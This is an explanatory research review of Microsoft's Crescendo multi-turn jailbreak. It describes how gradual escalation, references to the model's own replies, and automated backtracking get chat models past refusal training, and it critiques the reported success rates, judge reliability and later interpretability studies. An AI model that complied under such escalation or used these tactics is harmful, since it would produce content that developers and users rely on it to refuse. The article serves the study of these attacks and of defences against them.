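# Microsoft's Crescendo paper: a multi-turn jailbreak and what it showed about safety training

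## What the Crescendo paper claimed

Crescendo is a way of getting a chat model to write something that its developers trained it to refuse. The user starts with a harmless question related to the subject, then asks for a little more in each message, usually by referring to what the model has just written, without ever making the forbidden request outright. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, three researchers at Microsoft, made the method public in April 2024. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) reported that it worked for nearly every harmful task they tried by hand, on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA models.

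In the paper's lead example, ChatGPT and Gemini Ultra both refused the task when the user asked for it directly, so their safety training had some effect. The paper claims more broadly that this training didn't cover the same request spread over several turns.

### How a model learns to refuse

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing the probability of each token from the tokens before it. It is first trained on terabytes of mostly unfiltered text, which leaves harmful knowledge in the model, as Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Speak Out of Turn*. Developers therefore add safety training, which is further training (fine-tuning) that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

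In the simplest version, developers show the model prompts paired with the answers they want. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that this training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the wanted answer, and π is the probability that the model, with its current weights θ, assigns to each token of that answer given everything before it. The dataset D mixes ordinary questions and answers with harmful prompts whose "answer" is a refusal. Lowering the loss makes a refusal more probable after harmful prompts. This doesn't take many examples. The same paper cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the data and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The other common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback,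 which uses people's preferences between answers as the training signal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes both methods as aiming to reject harmful requests without making the model less useful.

The formula doesn't define harm, so the model has to work out from the examples what the refused prompts have in common, and it can get this wrong. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn to associate refusal with linguistic cues in the training prompts, including harmless ones, and then refuse innocent questions that share them. The paper is about over-refusal, but it seems just as natural that a model might answer a harmful request containing few of those cues. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three newer training methods on three open models and found that the choice of method changes how the model computes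 a refusal internally. It still cautions against treating any of the methods as a reliable defence.

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Russinovich and colleagues describe the aim as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. In its account of the attack, Microsoft describes stakes that range from getting an assistant to talk like a pirate to getting detailed instructions for illegal activities.

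Companies don't rely on safety training alone. Most chat products also have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's messages and that tells the model how to behave. Many have content filters too: separate systems that check messages going into or coming out of the model and block some of them. These protections fail in different ways. A system prompt only works if the model follows it, whereas a filter sits outside the model and can stop a reply that the model was perfectly ready to give. (This happened in a couple of the Microsoft team's tests on Gemini, where the model complied and a filter then caught the output.)

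### Why the whole conversation counts

A chat model does not remember a conversation from one turn to the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". To continue a chat, the application resends the earlier messages, including the model's replies, followed by the new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for Claude. Both companies can now also store the history themselves, but that mainly changes who keeps the transcript, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input. The context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can process at once, limits how much of the conversation can be included.

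Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks*, put this into notation that is handy for everything that follows. Write εᵢ for the user's i-th message and αᵢ for the model's reply. Then

$$\alpha_i = g(\epsilon_i \mid c_i), \qquad c_i = \{\epsilon_1, \alpha_1, \ldots, \epsilon_{i-1}, \alpha_{i-1}\}$$

where g is the model and cᵢ is the context. A good part of what the model conditions on is text that it wrote itself. A filter that inspects only the newest message, on the other hand, sees εᵢ and nothing else. An attacker who can put the harmful meaning into cᵢ while keeping every εᵢ bland has found a place where that filter does not look.

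### Jailbreaks in early 2024

Most published attacks at the time were single-turn, meaning that the whole attempt fitted in one message. Some were hand-written, like the "Do Anything Now" prompts that users shared online, which told the model to disregard its rules. Others used an optimiser. The best-known of these, GCG, searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request so that the model complies. The search needs the model's weights, so nobody could run it directly on a closed model like GPT-4. A third group, including PAIR, used one language model to keep rewriting a prompt until another model complied.

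Cheng and colleagues tabulate success rates on 50 harmful requests. PAIR succeeded on 94% of them against the open model Vicuna and 62% against GPT-4, but only 10% against the smallest Llama-2 chat model and 6% against Claude 2. GCG succeeded on 50% against that Llama-2 model. A reader could reasonably have concluded from the Claude 2 results that careful safety training was making progress, at least against this kind of attack.

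Russinovich and colleagues also observe that single-message jailbreaks often contain recognisable malicious text, so an input filter can block a prompt once it is known. The standard tests used single messages too. AdvBench, which many of these papers used, is a list of 520 harmful requests that a tester can send one at a time, each by itself. The researchers claim that all benchmarks at the time looked only at single-turn jailbreaks. That is slightly too strong, since their own survey of related work mentions a dataset of two-turn attacks, but most of the effort was going into single-turn jailbreaks.

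Training data leaned the same way. Zhou and colleagues note that the examples for safety fine-tuning typically came from single exchanges between a user and an assistant, while work with human feedback did use longer dialogues but kept each to a single topic. They connect this with "mismatched generalisation", one of two explanations for jailbreaks that Alexander Wei and colleagues had proposed in 2023: a model's abilities extend to situations that its safety training never reached. (The other explanation is that training a model to be helpful pulls against training it to be harmless.)

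### Earlier multi-turn attacks

Multi-turn attacks, which are jailbreaks spread over several messages in one conversation, predate Crescendo. At least two papers had described them by February 2024.

Zhou and colleagues broke a harmful question into milder sub-questions, asked the model these one at a time, and used the last turn to combine or invert the answers. As a control, they sent the same sub-questions together in a single message. With GPT-4 as both the target and the grader, 38–39% of conversations were harmful when the questions were spread over several turns, compared with just under 10% when they were sent in one. So spreading the questions out contributed to the attack's success, in addition to the gentler wording.

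Cheng and colleagues called their method the Contextual Interaction Attack. A second language model writes a few harmless questions, the target answers them, and the harmful question follows. They report success on 86% of the 50 requests with GPT-4 but 12% with Claude 2. They also stress the role of the target's own replies. In their preliminary trials, the attack failed when the questions were run together without the answers, and models seemed to treat text they had generated as safer than text from a user.

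*Chain of Attack*, a third method that often appears alongside these two, came after Crescendo. Yang, Tang and colleagues posted it in May 2024. Their program measures how close in meaning each reply is to the harmful goal and uses that score to decide whether to move on, rephrase or go back a turn.

Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, call the attack "a new class of jailbreak", but that is hard to sustain given the two February papers. The original paper's distinction between Crescendo and the Contextual Interaction Attack is more convincing. The Contextual Interaction Attack uses one call to a language model to produce all the questions before the conversation begins, whereas a Crescendo attacker reads each reply and builds the next message from the target's own words.

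### The attack and its threat model

The paper's title, "Great, now write an article about that", is an example of the messages used in the attack. "That" refers to the model's last reply, so someone who saw only this message could not tell whether the article was to be about gardening or something dangerous. Microsoft explains that its standard prompt filters could not at first detect any intent to jailbreak, because no individual message was a threat and keywords were not enough. No message looked unusual within the conversation either, since each step followed closely from the one before and added only a little. The company says that an attack usually takes fewer than ten turns.

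The paper is slightly inconsistent about how innocent the messages are. Russinovich and colleagues write in one place that Crescendo "does not use any adversarial or malicious text in its prompts", and in their conclusion that the prompts are "primarily benign". The second description is easier to defend, because a late message that asks for something angrier or more explicit isn't neutral, even though it is mild next to a direct request for hate speech. The argument requires only that no single message contains enough to trigger a filter or a refusal.

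Crescendo's threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker has and knows, is undemanding. It is a black-box attack, so the attacker needs no access to the model's weights and no knowledge of how the developer trained it. An ordinary chat window is enough, provided the system keeps a conversation history, as chat products normally do. The authors wrote 15 test tasks in categories that include profanity, sexual content, misinformation, hate speech, self-harm and illegal activities, so a "successful jailbreak" in this paper can be anything from a rude paragraph to dangerous instructions.

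To suggest why Crescendo works, Russinovich and colleagues compare its gradual escalation to the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the tendency of people who have agreed to a small request to agree to a larger one afterwards. The comparison describes the pattern well but is less useful as an explanation, because a person retains some sense of having agreed to the earlier request, while the model has only the transcript. The researchers also propose, more concretely, that language models tend to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves, and tested this with a small experiment on profanity.

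Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* came out on 2 April 2024, the same day as the first version of the Crescendo paper. It also exploits the context window, which had grown from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models, but it uses a single prompt where Crescendo uses several turns. The attacker writes a long series of fake dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. Anthropic tested up to 256 dialogues and found that beyond a certain number, adding more made a harmful answer more likely.

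Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking both fill the context with text that makes compliance the natural continuation. In a many-shot attack, the attacker has to supply the harmful text, so the input contains a lot of it. Anthropic had some success classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model, which in one case cut the many-shot attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. A check of that kind has much less to detect in a Crescendo attack, at least if it reads one user message at a time, because the text that would reveal the attack is in the model's replies.

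### Publication, and a program to run the attack

The paper first appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 2 April 2024, after Russinovich and colleagues had told the affected companies about the attack. They revised it in September 2024 and again on 26 February 2025, and presented it in August 2025 at the USENIX Security Symposium in Seattle, a major computer security conference. The current version also covers LLaMA-3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compares Crescendo with Chain of Attack, none of which was public when the first version appeared.

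To measure how often the jailbreak works, the authors built Crescendomation, a program that runs the attack automatically. Manual attacks can show that the jailbreak is possible, but their success rate depends heavily on the skill and patience of the person typing. A fixed list of test prompts would not work either, because each new message in Crescendo depends on the target model's last reply. In Crescendomation, one language model (GPT-4 in their experiments) receives a harmful task, questions the target, reads the reply and writes the next question. If the target refuses, the program deletes the refused question from the conversation and tries another, which the authors call backtracking. A judge model, also GPT-4, then decides whether the response fulfilled the task. This automation let the authors repeat the same attack many times on several models and count the results.

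## How often the attack worked, and what the figures mean

### The manual trials

Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand. They took ten of their fifteen test tasks and tried each one on seven systems: ChatGPT with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3, LLaMA-2 70b and LLaMA-3 70b. The attack succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations. The exception was an illegal-activities task on Gemini Ultra. The 69 include the two Gemini Pro replies that an output filter caught, which the researchers confirmed by repeating the tasks through Google's API without the filter. (They list Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models in these tests, but it has no row of its own in the results.)

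The scoring was generous, though. The researchers counted a task as a success if any one of up to four attempts worked, and in most attempts they edited and resubmitted any question that the model refused. They had also invented the attack, and they typed the messages and decided whether the output qualified. So the 69 successes are good evidence that the attack can work, but they don't measure how likely a given attempt is to work.

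Beyond its lead example, the paper also doesn't give a full baseline of how every system responded to all ten tasks when asked directly. Some of the tasks were mild (profanity, violence in a story), so a few of the 69 may not have needed much of an attack.

### The automated trials

Crescendomation's figures are easier to interpret. The program ran the attack ten times for each task. Each run allowed up to ten turns and let the program withdraw up to ten questions. A run counted as a success if the judge model accepted at least one of the target's responses.

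The paper reports two rates from these runs. The average success rate is the share of all runs that succeeded. The binary success rate is the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeded. The main comparison used 50 tasks from AdvBench and pitted Crescendo against four other attacks:

| Attack | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, binary | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
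| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

On GPT-4, Crescendo worked at least once on 49 of the 50 tasks, but 219 of the 500 individual runs failed. None of the five methods worked on the remaining task, which was in the self-harm category.

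The researchers repeated the test on GPT-4 with 100 random tasks from HarmBench, another standard collection of harmful requests. Crescendo's average rate was 63.2% and its binary rate was 91%, compared with 38.9% and 70% for many-shot jailbreaking. The researchers then succeeded on the nine remaining tasks by hand, so the earlier failures seem to be due to the program rather than the technique.

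### What "29–61% higher" means

The paper's abstract advertises "29-61% higher performance on GPT-4". A reader could easily take this for a lead of 29 to 61 percentage points, but the actual gaps are 16 points (over PAIR) and 34 points (over Chain of Attack). The advertised figures come from dividing each gap by Crescendo's own rate:

$$\frac{56.2-40.0}{56.2}\approx 29\%, \qquad \frac{56.2-22.0}{56.2}\approx 61\%$$

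This is unusual, because a relative improvement is normally measured against the weaker method's rate, which would give 41% and 155%. The paper's "49-71%" for Gemini Pro comes from the same unusual formula and corresponds to a difference of 40 to 59 percentage points.

The upper end of each range has another problem, because the researchers did not give Chain of Attack ten separate runs. It already runs several attempts in parallel, so they used it as provided. Its average and binary rates are therefore identical in the table, and the 61% figure compares two different procedures. Without Chain of Attack, Crescendo still has a clear lead of 16 to 21 points on GPT-4. The many-shot baseline may also be a little weak, because Anthropic had published no code and the researchers had to rebuild the attack themselves, with example dialogues from another dataset.

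### Average and binary rates

The binary rate looks far more alarming than the average, and most of the difference comes from the number of tries. Suppose that every run against GPT-4 had the same 56.2% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in ten runs would be

$$1-(1-0.562)^{10}\approx 0.9997$$

An attack that fails nearly half the time would therefore score almost 100%, and one with a 20% chance of success per run would score 89%.

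Real tasks aren't equally hard, and this pulls the binary rate down. If task i has a success chance of pᵢ per run, then over n tasks and K runs the two rates should come out at about

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i, \qquad \text{binary}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

PAIR succeeded in 40% of runs on average. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it should have succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 99% of them, but its binary rate was 76%, so it must have done well on some tasks and almost never worked on others. Crescendo's binary rate was 98% with the same number of runs, which means it had a real chance on nearly every task. But that figure means little without the number of runs, because the binary rate climbs towards 100% with more runs on any task where a single run has some chance of success.

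A company worried about a determined attacker should look at the binary rate, because the attacker can always start a new chat. The average is safer for comparing two attacks.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier study that compared one attack's best result out of 392 responses with another attack's single response and declared the first more effective. Russinovich and colleagues avoided the crude version of this mistake by giving Crescendo and three of its rivals ten runs each. But a Crescendo run can produce ten responses for the judge to consider, while a many-shot run is a single prompt with one response, so equal numbers of runs don't mean equal effort.

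### Differences between models and tasks

The researchers also ran Crescendomation on all fifteen of their own tasks against five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 and LLaMA-2 70b. Claude 3 and LLaMA-2 generally had slightly lower success rates and refused more often. The type of task seemed to matter more than the model. The attack succeeded in every run on every model for one self-harm task. Political misinformation was nearly as easy to elicit, but explicit sexual content was difficult to get from almost every model.

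Model size made little difference, which Russinovich and colleagues had not expected. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 had very similar results. Both resisted the hate speech task and the explicit sexual task in all ten runs, and the attack succeeded against both at least 20% of the time on every other task. This is only one model family, so the result doesn't establish that size is irrelevant in general. LLaMA-2 70b had also produced the hate speech text in the manual trials, so its resistance was not absolute.

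The paper also lists the fewest turns that any successful run needed for each model and task. Most of the 75 entries are below five, and 13 are exactly one, which means the attack succeeded in a single turn with the program's opening question. Each entry is the fastest of ten runs, so other runs on the same task may have needed more turns. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found a related pattern in two later multi-turn attacks, where on average about half of a successful attack's questions were enough to reproduce its result.

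### Judge errors

All of these automated figures depend on GPT-4's judgment of what counts as a success. For each response, it gives a yes-or-no verdict, a score from 0 to 100 and an explanation. GPT-4 has its own safety training, so it sometimes agreed that a response had completed the task but still marked it as a failure because the content was unsafe. The researchers added a second judge, also GPT-4, that reads the first judge's explanation and can reverse the verdict. They say this greatly reduced the number of missed successes but occasionally introduces new errors.

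The researchers also inspected the highest-scoring outputs by hand but don't report how often either judge agreed with a person. At least one result looks doubtful. On a self-harm task, GPT-4's best response scored 40 out of 100, yet the table of turn counts lists that task as jailbroken.

As an outside check, the researchers ran the responses through two commercial moderation tools, Google's Perspective API and Microsoft's Azure Content Filter. The tools flagged a lot of the output, but they detect harmful-sounding text and don't measure whether a response completed the task. For example, Azure gave LLaMA-2's output on the hate speech task the maximum severity rating, while the judge gave it a zero. Neither tool covers misinformation, one of the categories in which Crescendo did best.

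Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors on a success rate. If α is the true rate, then the rate one should expect to measure is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Take Crescendo's 56.2% on GPT-4. If the judge caught every real success but also passed 10% of the failures, the true rate would be about 51%. If it passed no failures but missed 20% of the successes, the true rate would be about 70%. These error rates are made up, but they aren't extreme.

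Later tests of automated judges have found errors in both directions. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels. One dataset contains 330 GPT-4o mini responses to eight attacks, including Crescendo, with outright refusals already removed. Human labelers counted only 73 as successful jailbreaks. One judge prompts a language model for a single overall verdict, roughly as Crescendomation's first judge does. About a third of the responses it marked as successful were not. The best judge, which splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores each one, was 95% accurate.

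By contrast, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that chat models used as judges were usually right when they marked an attack as successful, but missed many successes. Depending on the model, they caught between 6% and 65% of the responses that people had labelled harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported the most pessimistic results of the three, with judges performing only slightly better than chance on more than 6,000 human-labelled responses. That sample was hard to judge, however, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged.

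*A Coin Flip for Safety* also points out that an attack that makes many tries will collect false positives. Its experiments didn't include Crescendo, but the same concern applies. Ten runs of up to ten turns give the judge as many as 100 responses to assess for each task. If it wrongly accepted just 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, it would report a false success in about 10% of full-length runs and on about 63% of tasks. Crescendomation also feeds the judge's verdicts and scores back to the attacking model, which could steer the conversation towards responses the judge scores highly. Nobody has measured how much either effect contributed to the 98%, so the binary rate is more suspect than the average.

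### More turns or more tries?

The 2024 results don't compare Crescendo with sending the plain request ten times. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test on the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests, kept the wording unchanged, and sampled 50 responses to each with the model's output set to be more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best published jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had scored 88% with a similar number of tries. The researchers found that many of the requests, including ordinary questions about dating apps, broke no reasonable policy, which partly explains the high success rate. Still, an attack that reports its best result over many tries ought to beat repeated plain requests, and the Crescendo paper doesn't show that Crescendo does.

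In August 2025, Xiaoxue Yang and colleagues (not the group behind Chain of Attack) reported in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* that automated multi-turn attacks were roughly equivalent to resampling single-turn attacks several times, once they accounted for what an attacker learns from the model's refusals. If this holds generally, a good part of Crescendo's success comes from repeated attempts, and the gradual escalation adds less than the headline figures imply.

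Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *MultiBreak*. They built a collection of 10,389 scripted attack conversations, each two to six turns long, and compared them with single-turn jailbreaks that another program wrote for the same harmful goals. With one try each, the multi-turn versions succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. The researchers report that six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8% in the categories where single-turn attacks did worst.

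Some of this is due to selection. Song and colleagues kept newly generated conversations only if they had worked in most trials against a set of open models, so the comparison used harmful goals for which a multi-turn attack was already known to succeed. They also ran a fairer test with 50 new requests. On LLaMA-3.1 8B, the success rate rose from 8% for the plain request to 20.8% for conversations of two to six turns. It rose from 8% to 14.8% on a Qwen model and from 14% to 16.8% on a small DeepSeek model. With 50 requests, 8% is four successes, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

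The two findings are less contradictory than they look. *MultiBreak* compares one conversation with one message, but a four-turn conversation uses four messages. If all the requests were equally hard, four independent tries at 8% each would produce at least one success about 28% of the time. Because some requests are harder than others, the real figure would be somewhat lower, which is roughly in line with the 20.8%. So a conversation probably works better than a single message, but it is unclear whether it works better than the same number of single messages. Neither result settles the question for Crescendo. The *MultiBreak* conversations are scripts that, unlike a Crescendo attack, don't react to the target's replies.

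Resampling alone also does not easily explain the control experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which spreading the same sub-questions over several turns worked about four times as well as sending them together.

### Crescendo under fixed budgets

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful later check. It rebuilt five multi-turn attacks in one framework and ran them on the same 159 HarmBench tasks, with the same attacking model and limits. Each attack could take five turns. The generous setting allowed an attack to exchange up to 50 messages with the target, including retries, while the restricted setting allowed up to ten, with no restarts.

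Some attacks depended heavily on the larger budget. Without it, the success rate of ActorBreaker, which can abandon a failing line of questions and start another, fell from 65% to 31% on GPT-4o. Crescendo's rate hardly changed, going from 74% to 79% on GPT-4o and from 24% to 25% on GPT-5. The increase on GPT-4o is probably noise, since a few points either way is normal with 159 tasks. These results are evidence that Crescendo doesn't work only by persistence. But they cover only retries within one attack, so they don't show how much ten separate runs would add.

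The judging method made an even bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues rescored the generous runs and counted a success only if three judges agreed. Chain of Attack's success rate dropped from 92.5% to 49.1% on GPT-4o, and that of another attack, FITD, dropped from 86.8% to 17.6%. Crescendo's dropped by about nine points. All three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, so they could make the same mistakes.

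Under both the restricted budget and the three-judge rule, Crescendo scored 67.3% on GPT-4o, 63.5% on LLaMA-3 70b, 45.9% on LLaMA-3 8b and 18.3% on GPT-5. It had the highest score of the five attacks on the first three models. On GPT-5 it came second to X-Teaming (25.2%), a method in which several language models plan and revise the attack. Crescendo led X-Teaming by only 4 to 8 points on the other models, so the ranking of the two is uncertain. But the results still support the 2024 paper's broader claim that Crescendo is among the better automated attacks, and this test was much stricter than the original one.

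These percentages can't be compared with the 2024 ones to show a trend. Zhang and colleagues used a different attacking model (Qwen 2.5 instead of GPT-4), fewer turns, different judges and a single run per task. The LLaMA-3 70b results show how much these differences matter, because the attack worked on all ten tasks in the manual trials but failed on more than a third of the tasks in this study.

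Their appendix extends the test to 21 models, with up to 20 exchanges and only one judge. Crescendo's success rate ranged from 87% on Mistral's Ministral 3 8B to 21% on Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 73% on Gemini 3 Flash, 63% on Gemini 3 Pro, 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25% on GPT-5. Rates varied much more between developers than in the 2024 trials. Better safety training may not be the only reason, because closed models can come with filters and monitoring, and the test cannot separate their effects from the model's.

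## Why gradual escalation gets past refusals

A model that refuses a direct request may fulfil it after a few milder ones. Russinovich and colleagues proposed that this happens because the model has by then generated enough related text to override its safety training. They tested this explanation on LLaMA-2 70b, where they could see the probability of each possible next word.

### The swear-word experiment

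The researchers chose a mild task, getting a paragraph that contained a particular swear word, and needed only three requests. They asked first about swearing in general and then about that word. In the third request, they asked for the paragraph but referred back to the word without naming it.

They did not judge whole replies. LLaMA-2 tended to open a refusal with "I", as in "I cannot", and a compliant answer with "Sure", so they took the probability of "Sure" as the success rate and the probability of "I" as the failure rate. They then left out or reworded individual requests:

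| Requests sent | Success of the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First, second | 99.99% |
| Second, third | 17.3% |
| First, second, third | 99.9% |
| First, second, third reworded to name the word | under 1% |

Skipping the first request cut the third request's chance of success from 99.9% to 17.3%, even though the first request didn't mention the word or the paragraph.

The last row is the most informative. Both versions of the third request followed the same two turns and asked for the same paragraph, but the version that named the word almost never succeeded. So a suitable conversation was not enough to override the safety training. The word alone wasn't enough to trigger a refusal either, since the second request also named it and LLaMA-2 nearly always answered. LLaMA-2 seems to have refused because the newest message combined the word with an instruction to use it, which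 fits the argument by Xue and colleagues that models learn to refuse based on linguistic cues. Russinovich and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, that an attacker does better to refer to the model's own output than to state the task.

The researchers also tested how much of the model's second reply was needed by starting with only its first sentence and restoring the rest one sentence at a time. The probability of "Sure" generally rose as the reply grew, except where a sentence described the word as controversial. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but the probability still climbed to about 100% without it, so no single sentence was responsible, at least for this reply.

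These results come from one model and one fairly harmless task. The opening word is also only a proxy for compliance, since a reply can begin with "Sure" and then contain nothing useful. The drop to under 1% depends on one rewording, and another might have given a different figure.

### Looking inside two versions of Llama

In July 2025 a larger Microsoft team, including two of the researchers behind Crescendo, looked for the cause inside the model. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025) examines two versions of Llama-3-8B. One had ordinary safety training, and the other also had circuit breakers, a defence that Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024.

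Circuit breakers act on representations, the numbers inside a model that encode the text it is processing. In Llama-3-8B, each token has 4,096 of these numbers at each layer of the network. Zou and colleagues retrained the model on examples of harmful exchanges to minimise

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(R_{\text{original}},\,R_{\text{retrained}}\right)\right)$$

where R is the representation of the harmful response in each version of the model. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the training stops pushing once the representations are at right angles. A second part of the training keeps the representations of harmless text roughly where they were. The effect is to derail harmful output as the model produces it. When Bullwinkel and colleagues directly asked the protected model for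 text promoting self-harm, it produced a long string of nonsense.

Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time against a model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the ordinary model. The automated attacks covered ten harmful tasks, with 20 attempts per task on each model and up to ten turns per attempt. Zou and colleagues had reported an average success rate of only 3.8% for single-turn attacks not used in training the defence.

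The 3.8% comes from a different study with other attacks, so the gap is approximate. The comparison between the two Llamas is fairer, and there the circuit breakers lowered the attack success rate by ten points. That figure is also uncertain, because most of the drop came from two tasks, and on one weapons task the protected model did worse than the ordinary one. Most of the rates for individual tasks aren't multiples of 5%, as they would be if all 20 attempts counted, so some attempts were apparently left out. The team also found that the automated scorer's results didn't always match their own definition of success, so they carried out five successful attacks by hand for the detailed analysis.

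### Why the same answer looks more benign

To find out how the models represented these attacks, the team trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a representation as its input and predicts something about the text. These probes learned from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges, and labelled each token of a response as belonging to one group or the other. They were over 99% accurate on single-turn examples held back from training. (The team seems to have split the data by token rather than by response. If so, the test was easier than it sounds, because tokens from one response could appear on both sides.)

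The team then took the final response from each successful attack and varied how much of the conversation came before it. In the notation used earlier, with εᵢ for the user's messages and αᵢ for the replies, the model received the last k turns of an n-turn conversation:

$$x_k=\{\epsilon_{n-k+1},\,\alpha_{n-k+1},\,\ldots,\,\epsilon_n,\,\alpha_n\}$$

For each k, the researchers measured the share of tokens in αₙ that the probe labelled harmful. The text of αₙ was the same for every k, so any difference in that share had to come from the context.

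In both models, the harmful share tended to fall as k rose. Adding one earlier turn usually produced the sharpest drop, though one weapons task did not follow this pattern. When the direct request replaced the whole conversation, the harmful share of the same response rose considerably.

A token's representation depends on the text before it. Instructions that follow a blunt request resemble the harmful examples in the probe's training data, but the same instructions at the end of a longer, milder discussion look more like an ordinary answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo works because no message contains much explicit harm, so the model's representations stay in a "benign" region and the model keeps complying, even when its response completes the harmful task. Circuit breakers learned to disrupt representations like those of single-turn harmful exchanges, and the representations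 in a Crescendo conversation aren't similar enough to trigger them.

The later team sees this as matching the original paper's intuition, but the emphasis is different. Russinovich and colleagues described accumulated text overriding the safety training, while in the newer account the conversation keeps that training from being triggered. That would also explain why one explicit message was enough to bring the refusal back in the reworded swear-word request, although the later team did not examine LLaMA-2's representations.

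The evidence for such a general explanation is thin. It comes from five conversations, all successful attacks of the same kind, with no failed attacks for comparison. The team acknowledges that the probes may be detecting some difference other than harm between single-turn examples and Crescendo conversations. They also did not test the response after an unrelated conversation of similar length, which would have shown whether any extra text lowers the harmful share.

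### Whether it matters who wrote the earlier text

Both Russinovich et al. and Cheng et al. emphasized the role of text that the model generated itself. Bullwinkel et al. tested this by removing the markers that identify the assistant's turns and presenting the whole history as one user message. This kept the content the same but made the model's earlier replies part of the user's message.

The share of tokens labelled harmful hardly changed. The single-message version also still worked in most cases, though the model plainly refused one of the five tasks. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that the model gives special trust to text labelled as its own. The single-message version isn't a practical shortcut for an attacker, who would have to write the model's replies.

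However, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who wrote a passage more from its style than from its role label. The replies in the single-message version still read like an assistant's writing, so the test can't rule out an effect of perceived authorship. Checking for one would require rewriting the replies in a user's style.

In a second test, the team blocked the model from drawing on its earlier replies while it processed the final response, leaving only the user's messages. On some tasks, including one about illegal drugs, the response then scored as more harmful on the probe. On others the score changed little, and the team suspects that the user's wording had most of the effect there. So the replies can help make the last response look benign, but they don't always seem to be necessary.

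A larger study, *M2S* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result without looking inside any model. It condensed successful human-written multi-turn attacks into single prompts that left out the model's replies. The condensed prompts succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points.

That is strong evidence that an attack can work without real turns, but it doesn't show that turns never help. For each conversation, Ha and colleagues took the highest score from three condensed versions, so part of the lead may come from extra tries. Multi-turn attacks may also benefit from extra tries, according to Yang and colleagues' resampling explanation. Ha and colleagues also attribute some of the success to how they arranged the prompts, which may be a jailbreak technique in its own right. By contrast,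 Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that their sub-questions worked much less often when sent together than when spread across turns.

The most likely way to reconcile these results is that the turns mainly build up the context. An attacker who doesn't know the answers can get the target model to write them, and can adjust the next question if a reply goes in the wrong direction. Once the text is in the context, the number of messages it was spread across seems to matter less.

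### Harm that the model encodes but doesn't refuse

A more recent study complicates the idea that the conversation simply looks benign. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, examined Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks on three open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They computed a "harmfulness direction" by averaging a model's representations for harmful conversations and subtracting the average for harmless ones:

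$$v=\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They could then score a new conversation by how far its representation lay along v. They measured how well the scores worked using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

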